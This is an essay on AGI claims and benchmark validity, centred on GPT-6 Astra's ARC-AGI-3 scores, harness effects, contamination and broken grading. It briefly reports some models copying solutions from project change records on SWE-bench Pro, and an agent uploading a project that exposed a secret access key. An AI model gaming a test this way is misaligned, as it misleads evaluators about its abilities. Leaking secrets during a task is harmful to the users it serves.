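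In a February 2026 commentary in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that a system can have general intelligence without any goals of its own, as part of a broader case that AGI has arrived. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they accept that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user starts a task. "But intelligence does not require autonomy", they continue. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately, but only when asked. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and that people associate it with intelligence because humans happen to have both.

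Will Conner, commenting on the Daily Nous post, was shocked at how little argument this contained. Conner, who stresses that he isn't an expert, considers it plausible that any generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, he writes, language models lack general intelligence and can't acquire it even in principle. He is right that pointing to an oracle doesn't refute this idea, because someone who holds it will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent, however good its answers are. Sutton would deny it too, since he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

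Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a tension in the commentary, which describes AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but treats it as bias to require the tasks that involve a body. The same problem arises for autonomy. Deciding what to work on next is a cognitive task that people do every day, so it ought to count under the commentary's definition.

The way minds evolved doesn't settle whether these models have goals of their own. Barandiaran and Almendros stress that mental capacities arose in nature through the evolution of agency, not through playing chess. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues from language models, which can analyse reasons in depth while remaining passive, that the link between responding to reasons and initiating action is an accident of evolution and not a necessity. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, reverses the oracle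 comparison and describes GPT-like systems as agency without intelligence.

Conner's claim that language models are incapable in principle goes too far. A programmer could write a harness in a few lines of code that sends an oracle the question "What is the most useful thing to do today?" every morning and carries out the answer with tools. If the oracle gave excellent answers, the combined system would form new goals in new situations and pursue them, and it would be strange to credit the few lines of code with the intelligence. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that we can infer little about what a model can work out from its lack of initiative.

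However, the oracle would have to be good at answering that question. The evidence in late 2026 is unfavourable, at least in research, where METR's staff had no use for the evaluations that models designed. Choosing a worthwhile goal requires a sense of what has already failed, what other people need and what a month of work could achieve. A model may be much worse at this than at solving a problem someone else has chosen, and that gap would matter for general intelligence whatever one thinks about autonomy. A model that closed this gap could meet Conner's condition even if a timer had to start it each morning.

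## What does GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 show?

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few moves this takes. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, when no leading AI model reached 1%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. The weights were the same both times, so the result is evidence about the harness as well as about the model's ability to learn.

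### The games

The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

In an imaginary game, a player presses a key and a blue block moves right. After two more presses it stops at a grey line, apparently a wall. The block turns yellow when it touches a yellow cell, and the next level begins when the player pushes it onto a yellow outline. That suggests a goal, but level two has a green outline and no green cells, so the player has to discover that blue and yellow can be mixed.

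The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) breaks this down into exploring, modelling the rules, setting a goal and planning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that a model could make little use of what it learned in pretraining. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 for its competition. It made the semi-private games harder than the public ones and different from them. Its older benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consisted of static puzzles in which the test taker infers a rule from a few examples. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

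### How ARC Prize scores a level

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, without having seen it before. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and takes the upper median, which is the third-best of four or five. This is the human baseline h. If a model completes the level in a moves,

level score = (h / a)², but at most 1.15

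Suppose five people completed a level in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 45 moves, so that h is 20. A model that also takes 20 moves scores 100%. With 25 moves it scores 64%, and with 40 it scores 25%. With 16 it would score 156%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. ARC Prize stops a model at five times h, here 100 moves, and completing the level on the last of these would score 4%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, because only moves count.

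Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A model that fails only the last level can score at most 15/21, or 71%, on that game, however efficiently it played the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A score of 25% could therefore mean that a model matched the baseline on a quarter of the games and failed the rest completely, or that it finished every level of every game but needed twice as many moves as the baseline.

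ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 solutions in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten players solved the game r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. The blogger Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90% is therefore much too high.

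The scoring largely hides play above the human level, as the forum user momom2 complains. This is still true after ARC Prize raised the cap on a level from 100% to 115% and changed its baseline from the second-best player to the median. A model that needed half as many moves as the baseline on every level would score 100%, the same as a model that only matched the baseline. momom2 also complains that the scoring guarantees high human scores, but the average human score is 48%.

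### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the paper's April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for that model. Astra's score of 62.7% followed on 3 September.

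These official scores come from a plain harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models and now calls Standard. Between moves, it keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which relies on features of OpenAI's software. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run, which the table rounds to the nearest $100.

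| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

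OpenAI's launch announcement compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, but both older models used ARC Prize's plain harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private set, so later models can barely improve on it. Two papers from October, *VISTA* (2026) and *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), use the games to study harnesses instead.

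### Where the memory is

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) described the effect of these settings about five weeks before Astra's release. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 screens, while a long level can take a person about 50 moves.

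A model might work out by move 30 that red cells swap two of the keys, after ruling out three other explanations. If it writes down only "red swaps keys", its reasons for rejecting the others are gone by move 31, and it may test them all again when something unexpected happens later. If its reasoning is preserved, it can look up why it rejected them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. The model's memory of a game is therefore in the text and stored reasoning that the harness feeds back to it.

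ARC Prize changed both settings at once, so it is harder to tell which matters more. With effort set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that a better record of earlier moves accounts for much of the gain. In the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. Switching on each setting separately would test this guess.

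ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Its uniform rules make models from different companies comparable, but they are a strange way to test human-like learning. The people in the test centre didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move, and few of them would have done well if they had. The Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions in that respect. In both harnesses, the model has an advantage over the participants, who had no notepad, because its context can contain exact copies of recent screens.

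### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize says it had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need far more exploration than a person, and that this would continue to separate humans from machines.

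This is stronger evidence of learning than the score alone, because a model can't get such results by trying everything. But the human participants had little reason to save moves. They could press a key in a second to see what happened, and they earned $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer moves, whereas Astra can examine many possibilities in its reasoning before it makes a move, and the benchmark doesn't count that reasoning.

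Astra's notes show some of this work. In the game s5i5, where coloured mechanisms change length, Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes matched each operation to the coordinates of its button. Nobody had given Astra this notation. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Short notes are particularly useful in a harness that keeps only the notes.

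In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, a second for the combat rules and a third for the moving patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is close to the transition model that Sutton wants an agent to learn and correct, except that Astra built it in code and notes while its weights stayed fixed. The participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

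Astra cost much more than the human players. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus. If they solved 42% of the semi-private games, as they did of the public ones, each solution cost about $35, a tenth of what Astra's cost. They probably solved fewer, because those games are harder. ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity to power a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but this is a poor comparison because Astra's price has to cover chips and staff as well as power.

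In these tests with the Provider Adapter, lowering the reasoning effort setting steadily raised the cost, presumably because a model that reasons less before each move needs more moves.

### How new the games were

If the semi-private games were unfamiliar to Astra, its result would suggest that learning in a new environment is largely solved, at least over a short period. ARC Prize tried hard to make the games unfamiliar. It considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

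But a company doesn't need the exact games to prepare for them. The format has been public since a preview in July 2025, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The games are well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check whether a player has completed a level. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used those puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, such as 3 for green, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

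OpenAI states that its harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. That leaves open what Astra practised on during training.

There is some evidence that Claude Opus 5 has this problem. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, where it improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same genre, but his test can't show what Anthropic used or whether Astra has the same weakness.

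Models may also have improved at reading the screen rather than at learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public games, replacing the grids with short strings of text. Some of the logic was too spatial to translate exactly, but people no longer needed fewer steps than models in these versions. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from models' difficulty seeing shapes in a grid of numbers.

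ARC Prize says perception is not the limiting factor. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, though the screens were the same. However, the Duke harness let the model run Python code on its past observations, which could compensate for poor perception, so the comparison doesn't rule out perception as the limiting factor.

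Astra's result is still hard to explain by practice alone. A model that had only memorised common mechanics would have to test them one by one in each new game, wasting moves on those that didn't apply. Astra used half as many moves as people on games that its developer hadn't seen. The most likely explanation is that it can learn small systems of rules very quickly, though it's unknown how much practising on similar ones helped. A test in a format that nobody had announced in advance would give a better idea of how much the practice contributed.

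### How much credit the harness deserves

TNW attributes most of the 99.9% score to the assembled system rather than the model. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter (bottom row of the table), 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also reports that Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia.

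This is only part of the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had the same two settings in OpenAI's test and scored 38.3% at maximum effort on the easier public games. Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort on the harder games. Using a better model in much the same kind of harness therefore added about 60 points, compared with 36 from improving the harness around the same model.

What a harness contributes also matters. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* lists context, memory, tools and planning among the things a harness can control. A programmer who builds a planner for these games adds human insight that may not carry over to other games. For example, the Duke harness that helped Opus 4.6 so much on tr87 left it at 0% on bp35. Preserving the model's own reasoning, by contrast, adds no strategy. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus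 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them along with the cost.

So Astra found the rules and made the plans, and the harness kept them available. The 62.7% is more relevant to whether the weights alone are intelligent, but the higher figure matters more to a company deciding whether an agent can learn to use unfamiliar software, because the company can use the same settings.

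### What closed games leave out

OpenAI claims that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize agrees that it meets the standard, but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop thinks there isn't enough evidence to call it that yet. The foundation had presented its human results as proof that AGI had not arrived, but this doesn't commit it to calling Astra AGI. A model that fails at something ordinary people can learn in minutes lacks an ability they have, but one that succeeds may still lack others.

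The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, which makes learning much easier. If pressing a key opens a door once, it will do so again in the same situation, so one observation is often enough to establish a rule. A shopkeeper has more trouble learning whether a lower price attracts more customers. If the price cut raises average sales from 10 to 12 a day and customers arrive at random, she needs about 22 days at each price before the difference is twice its standard error. A competitor may also change his prices during those weeks. An agent that draws firm conclusions from single observations would do well on ARC-AGI-3 but badly at judging the effect of a price cut.

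Every game also has a goal that its designer chose, and the next level appears when the player reaches it. ARC Prize calls the ability to find this goal "goal-setting". Working out an unstated goal is a real achievement, and an agent with vague instructions needs to do it all the time. But a researcher choosing a project has no hidden win condition to find, and may wait years to learn whether the choice was good, while the player gets confirmation within minutes.

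The games also contain little to learn. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and Astra could write down the state of a game in a few lines. Its result is good evidence that an agent could quickly learn the rules of an unfamiliar program, or when a company's financial year begins. It is much weaker evidence that an agent could learn skills that take months to acquire and that nobody can write down.

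## How much does a high benchmark score say about general ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for the ability the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because they can't observe intelligence or personality traits directly and have to infer them from people's answers. AI researchers make a similar inference when they judge a model's "reasoning" by the number of mathematics problems it solves. Inferring general intelligence from a table of scores is a much bigger step.

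*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the benchmark papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete tasks from real work, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, and some newer benchmarks are much better.

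A score can mislead in four main ways. The model may have seen the test during training, its developer may have trained it for that kind of test, the grading may contain errors, or the tasks may be tidier than the work they represent.

### Test material in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. Each comes from a bug report that programmers have already resolved. The model gets the report and the old code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. A company that trains on public code will probably train on some of the answers too, which researchers call contamination.

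OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for whether models had seen the benchmark's problems in training. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns to draw out details they could not have learned any other way. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced its description and its fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also recalled a fix.

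This proves that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve as written. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem test. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. Some of this knowledge would help a programmer who works on the same public software, but it wouldn't help with a company's private code.

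Testing a model on newer material gives a more direct comparison. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have learned about the older flaws in training, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But Astra was far ahead of Sol on both versions, which suggests that the original benchmark ranked the two models correctly but greatly overstated how well they handle unfamiliar cases.

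### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score without seeing any of the questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, so there is no answer key to leak.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants get slightly different ratings by chance, the highest will be about two standard deviations above the average, so publishing only that rating makes the model look better than it is. The paper also estimates that training on data from the site could improve results on similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms. A model that won 25% of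 its comparisons could then win 53%, largely by learning what the site's visitors tend to ask and like.

Practising for a test isn't necessarily cheating. A student who practises for an essay exam may become a better writer, and a model trained on thousands of programming tasks may become a better programmer. But a model's score on a test that its developer trained it for doesn't show how far the improvement carries over to other work. Claude Opus 5 gained much less on Ning's private puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, which is a warning sign that its improvement may carry over only partly.

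### Tests that mark answers wrongly

OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description. A model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had chosen a different name. In another, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

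OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found about 82 of them faulty. If nobody could solve these without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so by then the benchmark could hardly separate a good programmer from an excellent one. The ceiling may be even lower, because some of the 362 unaudited problems may also be faulty.

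OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

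The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. A model could do this without cheating, because some of the faulty tests are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

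These faults make the final score hard to interpret, but they can't account for all the progress. Even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would explain only 30 of the 57 points gained. The other 27 had to come from sound tasks, though models may have copied some of those solutions too.

### Tasks that are tidier than real work

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using ordinary desktop software. The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes, and most tasks involve only one or two programs. In June 2026, Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab published *OSWorld 2.0*, a set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them.

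One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and look up personal details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The documents also contradict each other on one point, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about it before submitting.

None of this requires advanced mathematics. Yuan and colleagues found that the agents could generally operate the software and write code. They failed because they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived late, guessed instead of asking, and didn't check the result. The models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

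Task length explains only part of the drop from 83.5%. Even on tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24%. But length clearly matters, since no model in that comparison finished any task of more than 163 minutes.

The agents' mistakes could also do damage. One agent uploaded a software project to a shared site without noticing that a file in it contained a secret access key. An agent can meet the stated goal and still leave its user worse off, so Yuan and colleagues report these side effects separately from task completion.

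### Full completion and partial credit

Three months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The gap between this and Opus 4.8's 20.6% doesn't show how much better Astra is, because the two scores measure different things. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The 20.6% is the share of tasks in which Opus 4.8 passed every checkpoint. The 72.6% is a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed even if the agent didn't finish the task.

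| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |

Opus 4.8's partial score in the same run was 54.8%, so the scoring rule accounts for 34 of the 52 points between the two headline figures. The remaining 18 reflect a better model, but also a later release of the benchmark and a subset of tasks that work without internet access.

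A leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0*, published by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project, gives a rough idea of what Astra's full-completion rate might be. In several runs with partial scores between 68% and 74%, agents fully completed between 31% and 39% of the tasks. A similar rate for Astra would be a clear improvement on 20.6% but would still leave most tasks unfinished.

The choice of scoring rule can change the ranking. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but completed fewer tasks.

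Whether the full-completion rate or the partial-credit score matters more depends on what the user can do with unfinished work. Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't complete. A person may be able to finish a partly edited video, but correcting an expense claim with the wrong amount may take longer than writing it would have. Full completion is also a demanding standard, since a careful employee can easily miss one of 27 details. Reporting both figures for the same run solves most of this problem.

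Small differences between models mean little on either measure. With 108 tasks, a score of 20.6% has a margin of error of about 8 points in each direction. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, once with 44.3% of tasks completed and once with 31.4%, and doesn't explain the difference. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists 41.7% full completion and 77.9% partial credit for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading.

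### Why scores on different tests agree

Despite all these faults, different benchmarks mostly agree about which models are best. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Errors specific to each test can't easily produce that much agreement, so the scores must contain some real information.

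The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this agreement to place all models on one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No model has taken all of them, because old models would score near zero on the new tests and new models score near 100% on the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the index's solution, which links tests through the models they share. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B, and a newer one has taken tests B and C. Their scores on B show how far apart the models are, which makes it possible to estimate how much harder C is than A.

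Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from the statistics of school exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The older ARC-AGI puzzles have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and one with 150 should score 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

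The program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together make the observed scores most plausible. A model that scored 72% on ARC-AGI but 39% on WeirdML would have a capability of 150 based on the first score and 140 based on the second. The program would estimate a capability between the two and report a range of uncertainty.

The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two values fix the scale for every other model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. So a steady rise of 15 points a year doesn't mean that ability grows by a constant amount each year.

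### What the common factor proves

A single number summarises a model's scores across benchmarks surprisingly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This first component captures about half of the variation, and every benchmark contributes positively to it. A much weaker second component separates out models that are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of the models that score highest on it are Claudes, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

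The article discusses two possible explanations for the dominant first component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves their performance on everything, or many separate abilities that improve together only because developers pay for training in each. Either would produce roughly the same scores. The "Claudiness" component is slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't become equally exceptional at mathematics.

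Among pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Differences in release date and size can similarly raise the correlations between AI models' scores on different tests. For example, GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 would rank in the same order on almost any test, so including both raises the correlations. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. Kearns found that the dominant factor in an older collection of results appeared to be a proxy for the number of weights in a model. When he separated size from ability in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted results on new tests better than an earlier method had.

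The common factor may still be real. A larger model may really be better at many things because it learned more from the same broad collection of text, and that would be a kind of general ability. But a correlation across models can't show whether improving one ability also improves the others. The number of factors also varies between studies. The *ADELE technical blog* lists analyses that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to changing sets of models and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

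The common factor also covers only the abilities that somebody tested. If none of the 41 benchmarks required a model to learn a job over several months, a high index would not be evidence that it could. And a factor that predicts how models rank doesn't measure how much of a task any of them can do. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists it in first place with 15.8%. With ChatGPT instead of Codex as the harness, it scored 7.9%. Astra is among the best available models on both benchmarks, but someone who judged its accounting skills by its mathematics score would greatly overestimate them.

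People who build benchmarks prefer tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes gets little attention. A low score on a new benchmark therefore shows that agents still can't do some valuable tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

### From scores to finished work

Another way to validate a test is to compare scores with performance outside it. An employer would trust an entrance exam more if people who did well on it later did well at work. An AI model's results at work also depend on the people who use it and their organisation, so a disappointing result isn't always due to the model.

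The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, comes close to testing the AI system alone. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural plans and small games. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of the projects, while models of the time were already scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The limiting factor was the agent itself, because no colleague or manager could have held it up. The result predates Astra by almost a year, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

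In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Much of the slowdown came from the models' suggestions, which often needed correction or didn't fit the project. But the programmers contributed to it by continuing to use a tool that was slowing them down.

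Those models are now old, and METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, estimated a speedup rather than a slowdown. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. The main problem with the experiment was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some left out the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR therefore thought the real benefit was probably larger than its estimates, but it couldn't say by how much.

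Saving a programmer's time doesn't guarantee more finished software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of new software rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

Organisations are probably a large part of the bottleneck. Somebody has to review the code, decide whether it is ready and take responsibility for it, and AI doesn't speed up all of these steps equally. Downloads also depend on whether anybody needs another program. But poor code would produce the same pattern, because a careful team won't release changes that don't work. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to find out why teams held changes back.

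The gap between written tests and practical work was just as clear in biology. OpenAI's o3 had outscored expert virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of basic procedures. Everyone could use the internet, but only one group could also use language models from mid-2025. About 5% of the group with language models and 7% of the group without them completed the core procedures, a difference that chance could easily explain.

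The participants were probably the main bottleneck in this trial. A beginner has to know what to ask, describe what went wrong and then carry out the advice with steady hands. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual steps, and so few people completed everything that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, access to a model that scored highly on questions about laboratory work didn't make beginners competent at that work within two months.

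These studies show that a high benchmark score can't replace measuring the outcome, particularly when a person has to supply something the test left out. They don't show that benchmarks are useless for predicting outcomes. Three of the four studies began with models from 2025, and the results for programmers improved as the models did.

### What a test of general ability would need

A test of general ability should begin with a definition and a list of the abilities it covers. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of a composite ability separately. This would stop an excellent score in mathematics from making up for an inability to remember instructions.

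The tasks should be a random sample of the work people do, drawn from a broad list of occupations and everyday activities. Tasks chosen for convenience can give misleading results. For instance, problems from a competition that forbids calculators use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so Bean and colleagues warn that success on them doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. A random sample of 400 tasks would give an overall success rate accurate to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a system that does half of human work from one that does nearly all of it.

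A benchmark for general ability should use tasks and formats that developers don't know in advance. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general factor. If they do, models are probably transferring what they have learned to new problems. If they don't, developers may have to pay separately for each new ability. However, outsiders don't know what a company's training data contains, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for its model.

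People should take the same test as the model, with the same tools and an incentive to do well, and the results should include full completion, partial credit and cost. Opus 4.8's run on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 per task and completed only about one task in five, so each completed task cost roughly $350, not counting the work of checking which tasks were complete.

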